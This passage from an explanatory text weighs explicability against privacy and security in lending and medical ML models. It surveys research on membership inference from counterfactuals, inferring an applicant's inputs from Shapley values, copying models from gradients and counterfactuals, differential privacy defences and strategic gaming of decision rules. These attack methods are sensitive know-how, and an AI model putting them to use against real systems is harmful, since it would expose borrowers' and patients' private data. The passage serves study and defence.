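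Babaei and colleagues later repeated the distance attack with a different set of four methods. They measured how often the attack ranked a random training record above a random outside record, so guessing would score 0.5. On the same credit data, the attack scored 0.47 or 0.48 with all four methods, including the gradient method, for which Pawelczyk and colleagues had reported 0.58. Babaei's team didn't test the generative model, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 5.13%.

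Babaei and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no access to the bank's system. The attacker collects counterfactuals the bank has sent to many people and checks whether a candidate's record is unusually close to them. The attack scored up to 0.69 on a set of 6,172 criminal justice records, but between 0.49 and 0.53 on the credit data and about 0.51 on two large census datasets. They conclude that more realistic counterfactuals leak more, although their highest score came from a method they class among the less realistic ones.

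This attack matters to the bank even though its results were modest, because a limit on how many explanations each person may request doesn't stop applicants from pooling their letters. But the attacker needs many letters. Babaei and colleagues found that the attack worked best with 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals on the smaller datasets and 5,000 to 10,000 on the larger ones.

### What a positive result tells the attacker

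These experiments usually give the attacker equal numbers of training records and other records. Outside the laboratory, most candidates may never have borrowed from the bank, and then most positive results are false alarms. If *p* is the share of candidates whose records are in the training data, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of positive results that are correct is

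*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the highest rate that Pawelczyk and colleagues found, *t* is 0.0513 and *f* is 0.01. For 100,000 candidates, this gives:

| | Half are in the training data | One in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in the training data | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,565 | 51 |
| Wrongly flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Positive results that are correct | 84% | 5% |

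Suppose the bank has 200,000 past borrowers in a country of 20 million adults. If someone runs the attack on adults chosen at random, about 19 out of 20 positive results will be wrong. But if the bank had trained its system on 300 borrowers from a town with 600 adults, about five out of six positive results among the townspeople would be right. In both cases, the attack misses about 95% of the borrowers.

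Even when only one candidate in a hundred is a borrower, a positive result raises the probability from 1% to 5%. In general, it multiplies the odds by *t*/*f*, which is about five here. Whether that helps an attacker depends on what they already suspect. If a hospital's model leaked at the same rate, an employer who thought there was a one in five chance that an employee was among its rare-disease patients would raise that estimate to about 56% after a positive result.

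False alarms can also hurt people. If the same employer acts on a wrong result, an employee who doesn't have the disease could lose a promotion. An attack with a low success rate can therefore still harm people.

### Working back to the applicant's details

A letter can reveal private information about its recipient even if it reveals nothing about past borrowers. Many companies explain decisions with *Shapley values*, a type of feature attribution from game theory. The method starts with a reference applicant and replaces the reference values with the real applicant's values one at a time. The Shapley value of debt is the change in the model's output when the applicant's debt replaces the reference debt, averaged over every possible order of replacement.

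In a simple model, anyone can reverse this calculation. Suppose the bank's score falls by 2 points for every €1,000 of debt, whatever the other inputs are, and the reference applicant owes €7,000. An attacker applies twice with invented details and receives a Shapley value of −2 for a debt of €8,000 and −6 for a debt of €10,000. The attacker learns from this that each additional €1,000 lowers the score by 2 points. If the refused applicant then posts the bank's letter online, and it shows a value of −10 for debt, the attacker can work out that the applicant owes €12,000.

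More complicated models don't allow such exact results, but Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) showed in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* that an attacker can often get close. Their example is also a refused loan customer. They point out that others may see the customer's report, because companies send explanations to contractors who check their models, and customers may share them on social media.

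Researchers tested two attackers on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The first had records similar to the target's, requested explanations for them, and trained a model to predict the inputs from the Shapley values in those explanations. After 100 requests, its estimates were off by an average of about 10% of each input's range. The second attacker had no real records and requested explanations for random values. It could estimate at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%.

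The most accurate estimates were of the inputs that mattered most to the decision. In a credit card dataset, the average error was about 6% for the input most closely related to the model's output and 28% for one that was hardly related to it. When an important input changes, its Shapley value changes noticeably, which makes the input easier to estimate from that value. These are also the inputs the applicant most needs to hear about, and the bank can't solve the problem by leaving out the minor ones.

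Luo and colleagues argue that any meaningful Shapley value must reveal something about its input, since a value that revealed nothing would be pure noise. This argument assumes that the values and their errors are normally distributed. In a revised version of the paper, they replaced a theorem with an experimental observation after finding an error in its proof, but the attacks don't depend on that theorem.

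The result doesn't extend to every kind of attribution. On census data, the first attacker's average error was 0.077 with Shapley values, 0.153 with a method called DeepLIFT, and 0.188 with LIME, compared with 0.193 for guessing. But Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values, and someone might design a better one for the other methods.

The applicant already knows the debt is €12,000, so the bank's main problem is who else might see the letter. The bank can send it securely, restrict which employees and contractors may see it, and warn the applicant that the scores may reveal financial details. The warning is useful because an applicant who would never publish a bank statement might post a list of scores without considering what it reveals.

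### What the explanation adds

An attack that uses explanations may owe its success to something else. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of such attacks, therefore propose measuring the leakage that an explanation adds. If M is a measure of the attacker's success, the added leakage is

Δ = M(prediction and explanation) − M(prediction alone),

with the attacker's background knowledge and number of queries the same in both cases. For example, *Explanations Leak* (2026), by Ezzeddine and colleagues, used recordings of brain activity. According to Oksuz and colleagues, membership inference was 58% accurate without counterfactuals and 77% with them, a difference of 19 percentage points.

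Many studies change several things at once, so they don't cleanly isolate the effect of explanations. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which Liu and co-authors altered the parts of an image that an explanation had marked as important and observed how the model's confidence fell. The attack was very successful, but a version that altered images without using any explanation also did much better than older attacks, so part of the success came from querying the model repeatedly.

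If an attacker can identify past borrowers from the bank's predictions alone, withholding explanations denies the applicant reasons and does little to protect the borrowers. Shokri and colleagues found that explanations added no leakage when the attacker already knew the model's loss. But in tests on artificial data with thousands of inputs, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that distances to counterfactuals could reveal more than the loss did. The bank can't assume that either result applies to its own system.

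Oksuz and colleagues also distinguish five routes by which an attacker can get an explanation:

- The system gives it to the attacker in response to a query.
- The attacker works it out from the system's predictions, even if the system offers no explanations.
- Someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation meant for another person.
- An insider uses information from training or testing the model.
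- The organisation publishes a simplified model that explains the system as a whole.

If the bank stops sending explanations, an attacker can still derive them from its predictions. Publishing a simplified model instead isn't necessarily safer. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study by Naretto and co-authors in which such a model revealed more about whose data was used in training than the original did. The bank also can't take the simplified model back once it's published.

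The review concludes that "no explanation family is uniformly unsafe". Counterfactuals and attributions both leaked badly in some settings and hardly at all in others. The risk depends on what the explanation contains, how the attacker gets it, and what the attacker already knows and wants to find out. Oksuz and colleagues draw a similar lesson from *DeepLeak* (2026), which tested 15 explanation methods and possible defences. How strongly an explanation reacted to small changes and how many inputs it involved predicted leakage better than the type of method did.

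### Judging the risk in a particular system

These findings support the view that developers should settle the conflict between explicability and privacy in context, but they also make that harder to do, because developers can't look up a standard risk for a feature attribution. The bank has to attack its own system with and without explanations and compare the results.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting how leakage varies between records, because outliers and other difficult cases are often more exposed. If an attack on the bank's system did no better than guessing for 199,950 borrowers but reliably identified the other 50, its average success rate would look harmless. The bank might protect those 50 by removing their records and retraining the system, but it would then have to check whether the system misjudged new applicants like them.

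For the refused loan, the evidence mostly supports telling the applicant the main factors, because the application has few inputs and most attacks on similar data were about as accurate as guessing. The bank's own tests could still show otherwise. The bank has good reason to avoid showing applicants real borrowers' records and to keep each letter confidential to protect its recipient.

Detailed explanations pose a much greater privacy risk for the hospital with 150 rare-disease patients. A model trained on so few people is more likely to memorise their data, genetic data could easily add thousands of inputs per patient, and an attacker may already have good reason to suspect that a particular person is one of the patients. The hospital therefore has reason to show detailed explanations only to the treating doctors, even if an attack on a larger medical dataset has failed.

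## Whether explanations can be private and still useful

Suppose the bank's tests show that its letters help attackers identify some past borrowers. The bank could stop explaining refusals, or it could try to make the explanations safer. It can add random noise at some stage between the borrowers' records and the letter, or it can control who gets which explanation.

### What differential privacy guarantees

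Let M be the procedure that turns borrowers' records into whatever the bank releases, such as a trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ by one borrower. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one borrower's record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including the record can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

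Delta (δ) allows for a small chance that this limit fails. A common value is 1 in 100,000, which may be too high for the bank. A procedure that published each borrower's record with that probability, and otherwise released nothing, would satisfy the definition. With 200,000 borrowers, it would publish two records on average. The noise usually added during training doesn't fail this way, but the bank should still set δ well below one divided by the number of borrowers.

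The same formula limits membership inference. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain borrower's record was in the data. The probability of S is the attack's detection rate if the record was there, and its false alarm rate if it wasn't. Therefore

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and 1% false alarms, an attack can detect at most about 2.7% of the borrowers. This limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented, even if the attacker knows all the other records. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee was among the hospital's patients. If the hospital released a model with this guarantee, the employer could use it to raise that estimate to at most about 40%.

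The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. The limit is 7.4% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8. Manna and Sett (2024) point out in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* that companies often choose values above 7 anyway. They cite research suggesting that such values can still stop existing attacks, because real attackers know much less than the formula assumes.

### Noise in the model and noise in the explanation

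A bank can train its lending model with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much the model can reveal about any one borrower in the training data. The same limit applies to anything the bank later computes from the model alone, so it can send any number of explanations without exposing those borrowers further. But the limit no longer covers an explanation if the bank goes back to the borrowers' records to produce it, for example to find a similar borrower who got a loan.

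The bank can instead add noise when it produces each explanation. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) does this to protect the records that an explanation method consults. Each explanation then uses part of a privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a bank with a budget of 1 that uses 0.01 on each letter can send 100 letters. The paper's main algorithm makes the budget last longer by reusing explanations already released.

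Neither kind of noise automatically protects the applicant. Cresswell explains that noise added during training hides the training records but not the new application. A stranger who finds the bank's letter may be able to work out the applicant's debt as easily as if no noise had been added.

Protecting the applicant with noise would make the letter much less useful. Suppose the bank has only two possible reasons for a refusal, too much debt or too many missed payments, and wants to hide which one applies. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, each letter can be at most 2.7 times as likely for one kind of applicant as for the other. The bank could then name the right reason at most 73% of the time, since 73% is about 2.7 times 27%, and more than a quarter of applicants would get the wrong reason. Cresswell adds that the noise makes explanations differ each time, so an applicant who asked twice might get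 two different reasons. Secure delivery protects the applicant without making the reasons less accurate.

### What private training costs

*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports an early test of private training as a defence for explanations. The researchers took image models that others had trained on a large image collection, trained them further on smaller datasets, and then attacked the models' feature attributions. The table compares their results for one attribution method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with the theoretical limit for δ = 0.

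| ε | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms | Measured detection rate | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.6% | 96.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.0% | 96.6% |
| No noise | 100% | 15.3% | 96.1% |

Adding noise did not reduce accuracy here, apparently because it kept the models from memorising their training pictures. On photographs of house numbers, however, accuracy fell from 91.6% without noise to 84.1% at ε = 1 and 75.2% at ε = 0.5. The models had also done most of their learning on images that needed no protection, an advantage the bank may not have. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations were still useful, leaving that to later research.

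Manna and Sett trained three types of network to recognise pneumonia and tuberculosis in chest X-rays, with and without privacy noise, and compared the explanations for images that both versions classified the same way. The private models were nearly always about as accurate as the originals, but their explanations were very different. With two of the five explanation methods, more than 45% of the pixels counted for the diagnosis in one version and against it in the other. With the other three, the average rank correlation between the explanations never exceeded 0.32, where 1 would mean that the pixels had the same order of importance in both.

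A patient needs an explanation from the model that made the diagnosis. If the private model relies on different parts of the X-ray than the non-private model does, its explanations should differ too. That difference would be a serious problem if the hospital used one model to explain the other's diagnoses. Manna and Sett assume that the two models reach their diagnoses in similar ways, and their comparison can't show whether the explanations or the models changed.

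Tests of *faithfulness*, meaning how well an explanation reflects what its own model does, have given conflicting results. Cresswell cites a study that found faithfulness deteriorated severely after private training across many models and types of data. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three measures of faithfulness changed little, whether the researchers made the training data, the training or the explanations private. Private training made the models less accurate, but protecting only the explanations left accuracy unchanged.

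Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) used the data closest to the bank's in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*. They trained random forests, collections of decision trees that vote, on four datasets, including one of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Each explanation is a list of conditions taken from the trees, such as having paid on time for the last three months. With ε at 1 or below, membership inference did no better than guessing.

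The noise explains little of this, because attacks on the credit model failed even without it. This kind of forest chooses the factors in its trees at random, which makes it hard for the model to memorise anyone. The credit model had also learned very little. It was right about 78% of the time, and about 78% of the customers in that dataset paid, so predicting that everyone would pay would have been about as accurate.

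Very strong privacy harmed explanations most. At ε = 0.01 and below, they became less precise, so a smaller share of the people who met the stated conditions got the stated result. At ε = 0.1 and 1, precision was closer to its level without noise. In forests of 1,000 trees, explanations with and without privacy included almost the same factors, but partly because they were long enough to include most of the available factors.

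The thresholds changed more. For example, one forest might treat a monthly bill above $400 as a bad sign and the other a bill above $600. These changes were about as large with weak privacy as with strong privacy, so some of them may come from the random way the trees are built. Applicants can still act on a changed threshold if the bank uses that forest to decide, but they would be misled if the bank decided with the original model and took its explanations from the private one.

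### Private counterfactuals

In February 2026, *Explanations Leak* combined private training with *active learning*, in which a model trains on a small sample and then repeatedly adds the records it is least sure about. The idea was that a record the model never uses can't be exposed. The researchers tested the combination on models that used brain recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open, and Wi-Fi signals to predict which building a phone was in.

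Private training alone reduced accuracy on the brain recordings from 96% to 90% at ε = 10 and 82% at ε = 1. On the Wi-Fi data, it fell from 100% to 86% and 40% at the same ε values. When the researchers added active learning with noise at each step, accuracy on the brain recordings was about the same as with private training alone, and the results on the Wi-Fi data were mixed. When they first chose the records by active learning and then trained privately on them, accuracy was lower than with private training alone in nearly every test, including 66% instead of 82% on the brain recordings at ε = 1.

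Counterfactuals also undid much of the protection. With noise added at each step of active learning on the brain recordings (ε = 3), the attack missed 54% of the training records when it used only predictions, but 14% when it also used counterfactuals. With private training alone at the same ε, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%, slightly above the 77% it reached against a model with no defence.

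These results don't contradict the mathematics. The researchers made the model private, but they produced the counterfactuals with NICE, which copies values from real training records, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without false alarm rates. If half of the tested records came from the training data, an attack with 27% accuracy would be effective, because the attacker could reverse every answer and be right 73% of the time.

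*Explanations Leak* found that privacy had little effect on the quality of the counterfactuals, measured by how far each one was from the original record and how many inputs it changed. Applicants benefit from advice that asks for few, small changes. But at ε = 1 the Wi-Fi model was wrong 60% of the time, and its counterfactuals could still score well on both measures. A refused applicant could get short, simple advice on how to satisfy a model that shouldn't have refused them. The paper calls for studies of whether people can still use such explanations.

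Another option is to build the noise into the method that generates the counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues describe an earlier study that did this and found that the private counterfactuals were much less helpful to attackers trying to copy the model but still somewhat useful as advice.

### DeepLeak and what counts as useful

Private training requires the bank to rebuild its model. *DeepLeak*, published in January 2026, changes only the explanations. It tests 15 explanation methods on two sets of photographs and one set of traffic sign images.

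For explanation methods with adjustable settings, such as the number of segments they divide a picture into, DeepLeak searches for a combination that leaks little and keeps the explanation useful. For other methods, it cuts off extreme scores, sets very small ones to zero and adds noise. Leakage, measured as the share of training records that an attack detects with 0.1% false alarms, fell by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. For Shapley values on one set of photographs, leakage fell from 5% to zero.

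DeepLeak sometimes did better than private training, especially with ProtoDash, a method that explains a decision by showing typical examples from the data. DeepLeak cut this method's leakage to zero on all three datasets. Private training cut it from 53% to 14% on the traffic signs, but only from 15% to 14% on one set of photographs and from 15% to 12% on the other. Some leakage probably remained after private training because noise in the model doesn't hide a real record that the explanation shows.

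However, DeepLeak measured usefulness by stability, or how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The researchers also considered a measure of faithfulness but found that its values varied too widely between methods. Stability matters to the applicant, since two people with nearly identical finances should get nearly identical reasons. But it doesn't show whether the reasons are true, because the bank's explanations would be perfectly stable if it told everyone that their debt was too high.

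On the traffic signs, adding noise alone to one method even made its explanations 88% more stable by this measure. A refused applicant needs to know what counted against them and what they could correct or change, and random noise can't make that clearer. The 3.3% is therefore weak evidence of what the bank's applicants would lose.

DeepLeak's privacy results are also less certain than a mathematical guarantee, because the system chose its settings by testing them against its own attack, and a different attack might still succeed. The researchers first practised the attack on training records and other records from the same source, and it detected at most about 0.5% of the training records. It became much stronger when they took the other records from a different source, so it may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. The bank's past borrowers and new applicants are probably more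 alike than records from two different sources.

### Giving different people different explanations

The bank can also keep its explanations accurate while limiting how much each person sees. Each letter could give one of four standard reasons, such as too much debt or too many missed payments. A choice among four carries at most two bits of information, far less than a list of exact scores for every input. Below the reason, the bank could print the income, debt and missed payments it has on file for the applicant. These figures would let the applicant spot errors and would reveal nothing about past borrowers, but a stolen letter would expose more about the applicant.

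Even if each letter is short, an attacker who sends 1,000 invented applications could collect up to 2,000 bits, so the bank also needs to limit requests. If it adds noise to its explanations, it should store each one and resend the same copy when asked again. Otherwise an attacker could request 100 versions, average them and remove about 90% of the noise.

Auditors who check the system for unfairness need more detail than applicants, and they can work with full explanations on the bank's own computers. For the hospital, Manna and Sett propose a similar arrangement in which a doctor sees the X-ray, the prediction and the explanation, and the patient gets the results only after the doctor approves them.

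Oksuz and colleagues match defences to the routes by which explanations reach attackers, and find that no single defence closes them all. Applied to the bank, their analysis looks roughly like this:

| Defence | Whom it mainly protects | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Noise during training | Past borrowers | Letters that reveal the applicant's own finances, and explanations that show real records |
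| Noise in the explanation | The people whose data the bank chose to protect | Predictions, from which attackers can build their own explanations |
| Short standard letters | Past borrowers and applicants, without a guarantee | Predictions, and large collections of letters |
| Limits on requests | Past borrowers | Multiple accounts, pooled letters and stolen letters |
| Full explanations for auditors only | Past borrowers and applicants | Misuse by insiders, and anything an auditor publishes |

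Protecting only one kind of output can leave a model's training records easy to identify. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test of a defence that disguised a model's confidence scores but left its explanations unchanged. An attack that used the explanations still ranked a training record above a non-training record about 87% to 89% of the time.

Tiered access, unlike noise, requires an applicant who gets one of four standard reasons to trust that someone else has checked the rest. That may be acceptable if the auditor is independent and the applicant can ask for a review, but it is a weaker form of explicability than letting the applicant check the reasons.

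### When the explanation has to give way

An explanation can be both private and accurate if it would have been much the same without any one person's record. The bank's letter about debt easily meets this condition, because the model learned from thousands of past borrowers that heavy debt makes default more likely, and removing one of them would change almost nothing. Explicability and privacy therefore barely conflict when an explanation gives the main factors drawn from a large group.

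Explanations conflict with privacy when a decision depends on one person's record. Suppose a bank's model refuses a fisherman a loan because the only fisherman in its training data defaulted. A truthful explanation would expose that borrower. Private training would largely prevent this problem because it limits how much the model can rely on any single record. The model would then be unlikely to refuse the second fisherman because of the first one's default. The bank would lose some information, but one default is poor evidence about other fishermen.

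The hospital could lose much more. If only one of its 150 patients had the same mutation as a new patient, the earlier patient's history may be the best evidence available. A private model would largely ignore that history, and the new patient might get worse treatment. A model without noise could use it, but a full explanation would then describe the earlier patient's illness. If the hospital uses that model and shows full explanations only to the treating doctors, the new patient gets a less specific explanation.

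## When security is a reason to withhold explanations

Even if an explanation exposes nobody's records, a bank may want to withhold it for security. Companies use "security" to refer to three different worries. A rival could use explanations to copy the bank's model, an attacker could use them to find applications that fool it, and applicants could use them to get approved without becoming any more likely to repay. Whether a worry justifies withholding an explanation depends on who would be hurt and whether secrecy would protect them.

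### Copying a model

*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers. Without explanations, an attacker submits many invented applications, records the decisions and trains a new model to reproduce them. Explanations speed this up because they contain more information than a yes or no.

A linear model is the easiest to copy. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. One kind of feature attribution, the *gradient*, gives the rate at which the score changes as each input changes. In a linear model those rates are the weights, so a single gradient reveals the whole model.

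Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that gradients also make neural networks easier to copy. Their copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, whereas a copy made from only the network's answers needed 1,000 queries. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference.

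These were small networks and simple pictures. Ten gradients also contain much more information than ten answers, since each gradient has a number for every one of a picture's 784 pixels. When Milli and colleagues copied two larger networks trained on colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little in one test where the copy was of a different type from the original. The explanation service in the study was also hypothetical. Oksuz and colleagues describe a later attack that needed 2.5 million gradient queries to do what had previously taken 20 million. If each query were a loan application, a bank would still notice that many.

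Counterfactuals can let an attacker copy a decision tree exactly. A tree applies a series of thresholds, such as a debt of €9,000, and the nearest counterfactual to a refused application lies at one of them. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use each counterfactual to find a threshold, split the possible applications at that threshold, and repeat until they have found every threshold. The copy gives the same answer as the original for every possible input. On several datasets, including one of credit card customers, their method needed far fewer queries than the only earlier method that guaranteed an exact copy.

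The method requires the nearest possible counterfactual within any range of applications the copier chooses, which is much more than a refusal letter provides. It can also take a long time. With ten thresholds on each of five inputs, the worst case is about 100,000 queries. The method works in principle for random forests, but Khouna and colleagues tested it on forests using only one dataset, which had five inputs.

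The bank can't protect itself just by sending less exact counterfactuals, though. Two older attacks, which build approximate copies of the model, worked better with counterfactuals that were not the nearest ones, apparently because those were more varied. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) presents an attack that works with counterfactuals that are only reasonably close to the decision boundary, and its theory covers some neural networks as well. Oksuz and colleagues also point out that differential privacy protects the people in the training data but doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

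The risk that someone will copy the model justifies limits on how many explanations the bank gives out and how exact they are, but it isn't a good reason to refuse one applicant an explanation. A single explanation reveals only a small part of a model, unless it gives the gradient of a linear model, and a letter that names the main factors contains no gradient.

### Finding inputs that fool a model

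A copy of the bank's model is useful to fraudsters as well as competitors. Fraudsters can experiment on it in private, and inputs that fool a copy often fool the original too. Explanations may also help them directly, because a counterfactual differs from an adversarial input only in whether the change ought to affect the decision.

Suppose the bank tells an applicant that €3,000 less debt would have been enough for approval. People with less debt are more likely to repay, so an applicant who makes that change becomes a better risk. If the bank's system instead finds that a different job title would have been enough, telling the applicant would show fraudsters what to write on the form. A feature attribution with a high score for job title would reveal the same weakness less precisely.

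But the model had this weakness before the bank sent the letter, and a fraudster could find it by trial and error. The bank can look for it more easily by generating thousands of counterfactuals before it sends any letters and picking out those that depend on details with no bearing on repayment. It can then retrain the model to ignore those details. If the bank still wants to withhold explanations because they help attackers, it should first measure how much more successful they make attacks, as Oksuz and colleagues propose for privacy leaks.

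Secrecy is more useful when attackers get few attempts. A fraudster whose stolen card stops working after two blocked payments learns little by trial and error, so an explanation of the first block could help them a great deal. This situation arises much more often with the bank's fraud detector than with its loan model.

### Gaming and improvement

People can also change their behaviour to suit a rule without attacking anything. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. This number predicts success at school, but once parents hear about the rule and fill their attics with books nobody reads, it no longer predicts much.

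Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game with two moves. A decision-maker publishes a rule *f*, which gives each person +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. A person with features *x* then changes them to whatever *y* maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *c* is the cost of the change. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so people change their features if that gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The decision-maker tries to choose the rule that will classify people correctly after they have reacted to it.

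Often this means raising the threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) discusses a case that fits the bank well. Suppose applicants with a score of at least 50 repay their loans, and anyone can add up to two points with tricks that don't affect repayment. If the bank sets the threshold at 50, applicants with 48 and 49 can use the tricks to get loans. If it sets the threshold at 52, they can't, but applicants with 50 and 51, who would repay, now need the tricks to get a loan.

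This model assumes that whatever people change is irrelevant to what the rule is meant to detect. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) drop that assumption in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They call a change *improvement* if it causes a better outcome, and *gaming* if it causes only a better prediction.

A bank refuses a loan to an applicant who owes €12,000 and explains that a debt of €9,000 would have been low enough. If the applicant pays off €3,000, their monthly payments fall and the new loan becomes easier to repay, so the explanation has given the bank a better customer. If the applicant only writes €9,000 on the form, the loan is no easier to repay, but the bank needn't hide the rule to prevent this because it already checks debts against outside records. Moving the debt to a relative's name for a month is harder to detect, since the records will then match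 the form.

Whether applicants improve or just game the bank's rule depends partly on how the bank designs it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, explain this with a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds three points on the test, an hour of copying answers adds three on the homework, and an hour of studying adds two on each. If only the test counts, students do best by cheating. If both count equally, they do best by studying, because an hour of it adds 2 points to the overall grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5.

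But suppose each trick adds five points an hour. A student who splits an hour between the tricks gains 2.5 points on each piece of work, which is better than studying, however the teacher weights the two pieces. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if people can replace the effort the evaluator wants with other effort that raises their marks more, no rule based on those marks will make them choose the wanted effort, and that otherwise a simple weighted sum is enough.

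For a lender, this is a reason to rely on causes of repayment. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) contrasts income, which might affect whether someone can repay, with education, which might predict repayment only because both reflect a person's social background. The paper proves that a demanding rule based only on causes can end up making no errors, because the applicants it turns away improve until they can repay. The proof assumes that hidden factors make the outcome uncertain only within a limited range, and that everyone in that range is able to move out of it. The second assumption may not hold in lending, since many people whom a bank refuses don't have €3,000 to spare, and the paper tested its theory on artificial data.

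Even when people can improve, they may prefer manipulation. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold prefer easy manipulation that may fail to harder improvement that is certain to work. The refused applicant was only slightly below the threshold, so the bank has reason to check the next application carefully. But applicants this close to the threshold also have the most use for an explanation.

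### What happens when a lender hides its rule

Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would solve the problem, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from decisions, but they accepted that some systems might need it anyway. Researchers have since tried to measure the effects of secrecy.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the lender's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. The paper estimates it using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online marketplace where people lend to each other. The simulated lender had raised its approval threshold to allow for gaming, and each simulated applicant guessed the rule from other applicants' results.

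Keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and still by about four when they had seen 4,096. The lender expected applicants to adjust correctly, but they made the wrong changes. When applicants knew little, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy people it would have approved under an open rule. One user in the Prosper network would have got a loan by changing nothing. But nearly all of this user's contacts had been unsuccessful, so the simulated applicant made changes to avoid the same result, and the lender refused the request because of those changes.

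The study shows that secrecy can badly hurt a lender that plans for informed applicants, but not that it always does. The applicants' reactions were simulated, and the "correct" decisions were based on Prosper's own risk scores, not on repayments. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker who keeps changing a hidden rule while people react to a weighted average of the old ones. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In some situations, secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. This is a mathematical limit and not a forecast, but it weakens the case for lenders frequently changing a secret rule to stay ahead of applicants.

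The best evidence from real people slightly favours secrecy. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use mobile phone records to assess borrowers. An app predicted participants' characteristics from their phone use, and some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as high earners. When the researchers revealed how the app made its predictions, the performance of ordinary models fell by 23% on average.

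The researchers had also paid participants to change particular habits, to find out how hard each was to fake. People could easily send more texts, for example, but had more trouble changing how many they received. Models that accounted for this difficulty lost only about 8% when the researchers revealed them. A developer who has measured the loss from openness only with an ordinary model may therefore have greatly overestimated it.

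Secrecy did harm in the Prosper simulation and some good in the Kenyan study, perhaps because the simulated applicants could learn from other people's results, while the Kenyan participants who got no details had little to learn from. If so, a hidden rule works best while it is new, and a bank that has sent out refusals for years can expect less benefit from hiding its rule. Applicants also learn at different speeds. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrecy favours insiders who know how a system works, and in the Prosper data it did most harm to people with few connections.

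### Concealment and the faults it hides

Cryptographers have long accepted Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should be secret, because an army can replace a stolen key much more easily than a whole system. For the same reason, Björkegren and colleagues criticise companies that keep a decision rule secret and update it from time to time. These companies are vulnerable if the rule leaks, and they may take years to notice that someone has gamed it.

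The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because every loan decision reveals a little about the bank's rule, whereas a good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key however often people use it. A lending model also has no equivalent of a key, a small part that the bank could keep secret while safely publishing the rest. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't oblige the bank to publish its model. It does imply that the bank should expect fraudsters to learn the rule eventually, and should choose inputs that are hard to fake or that it can check.

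Secrecy also hinders people who would report faults. A refused applicant who sees an incorrect debt in the bank's explanation can tell the bank, and researchers who know how a model works can test it, as those who rebuilt NarxCare's risk model did. Fraudsters look for faults too, but because they stand to gain money, they will make an effort even without explanations, while most honest applicants won't. A bank that hides everything may therefore lose a larger share of its helpful critics than of its attackers. If the bank fears that faults will become public before it can fix them, it can ask researchers to report to it first, as software companies do.

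Making a model robust can improve its explanations. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared image models with and without adversarial training. The gradients of ordinary models looked like noise to people, while those of adversarially trained models followed the edges and shapes of objects. This is probably because ordinary models react to tiny changes in many pixels, and adversarial training teaches them to ignore those changes.

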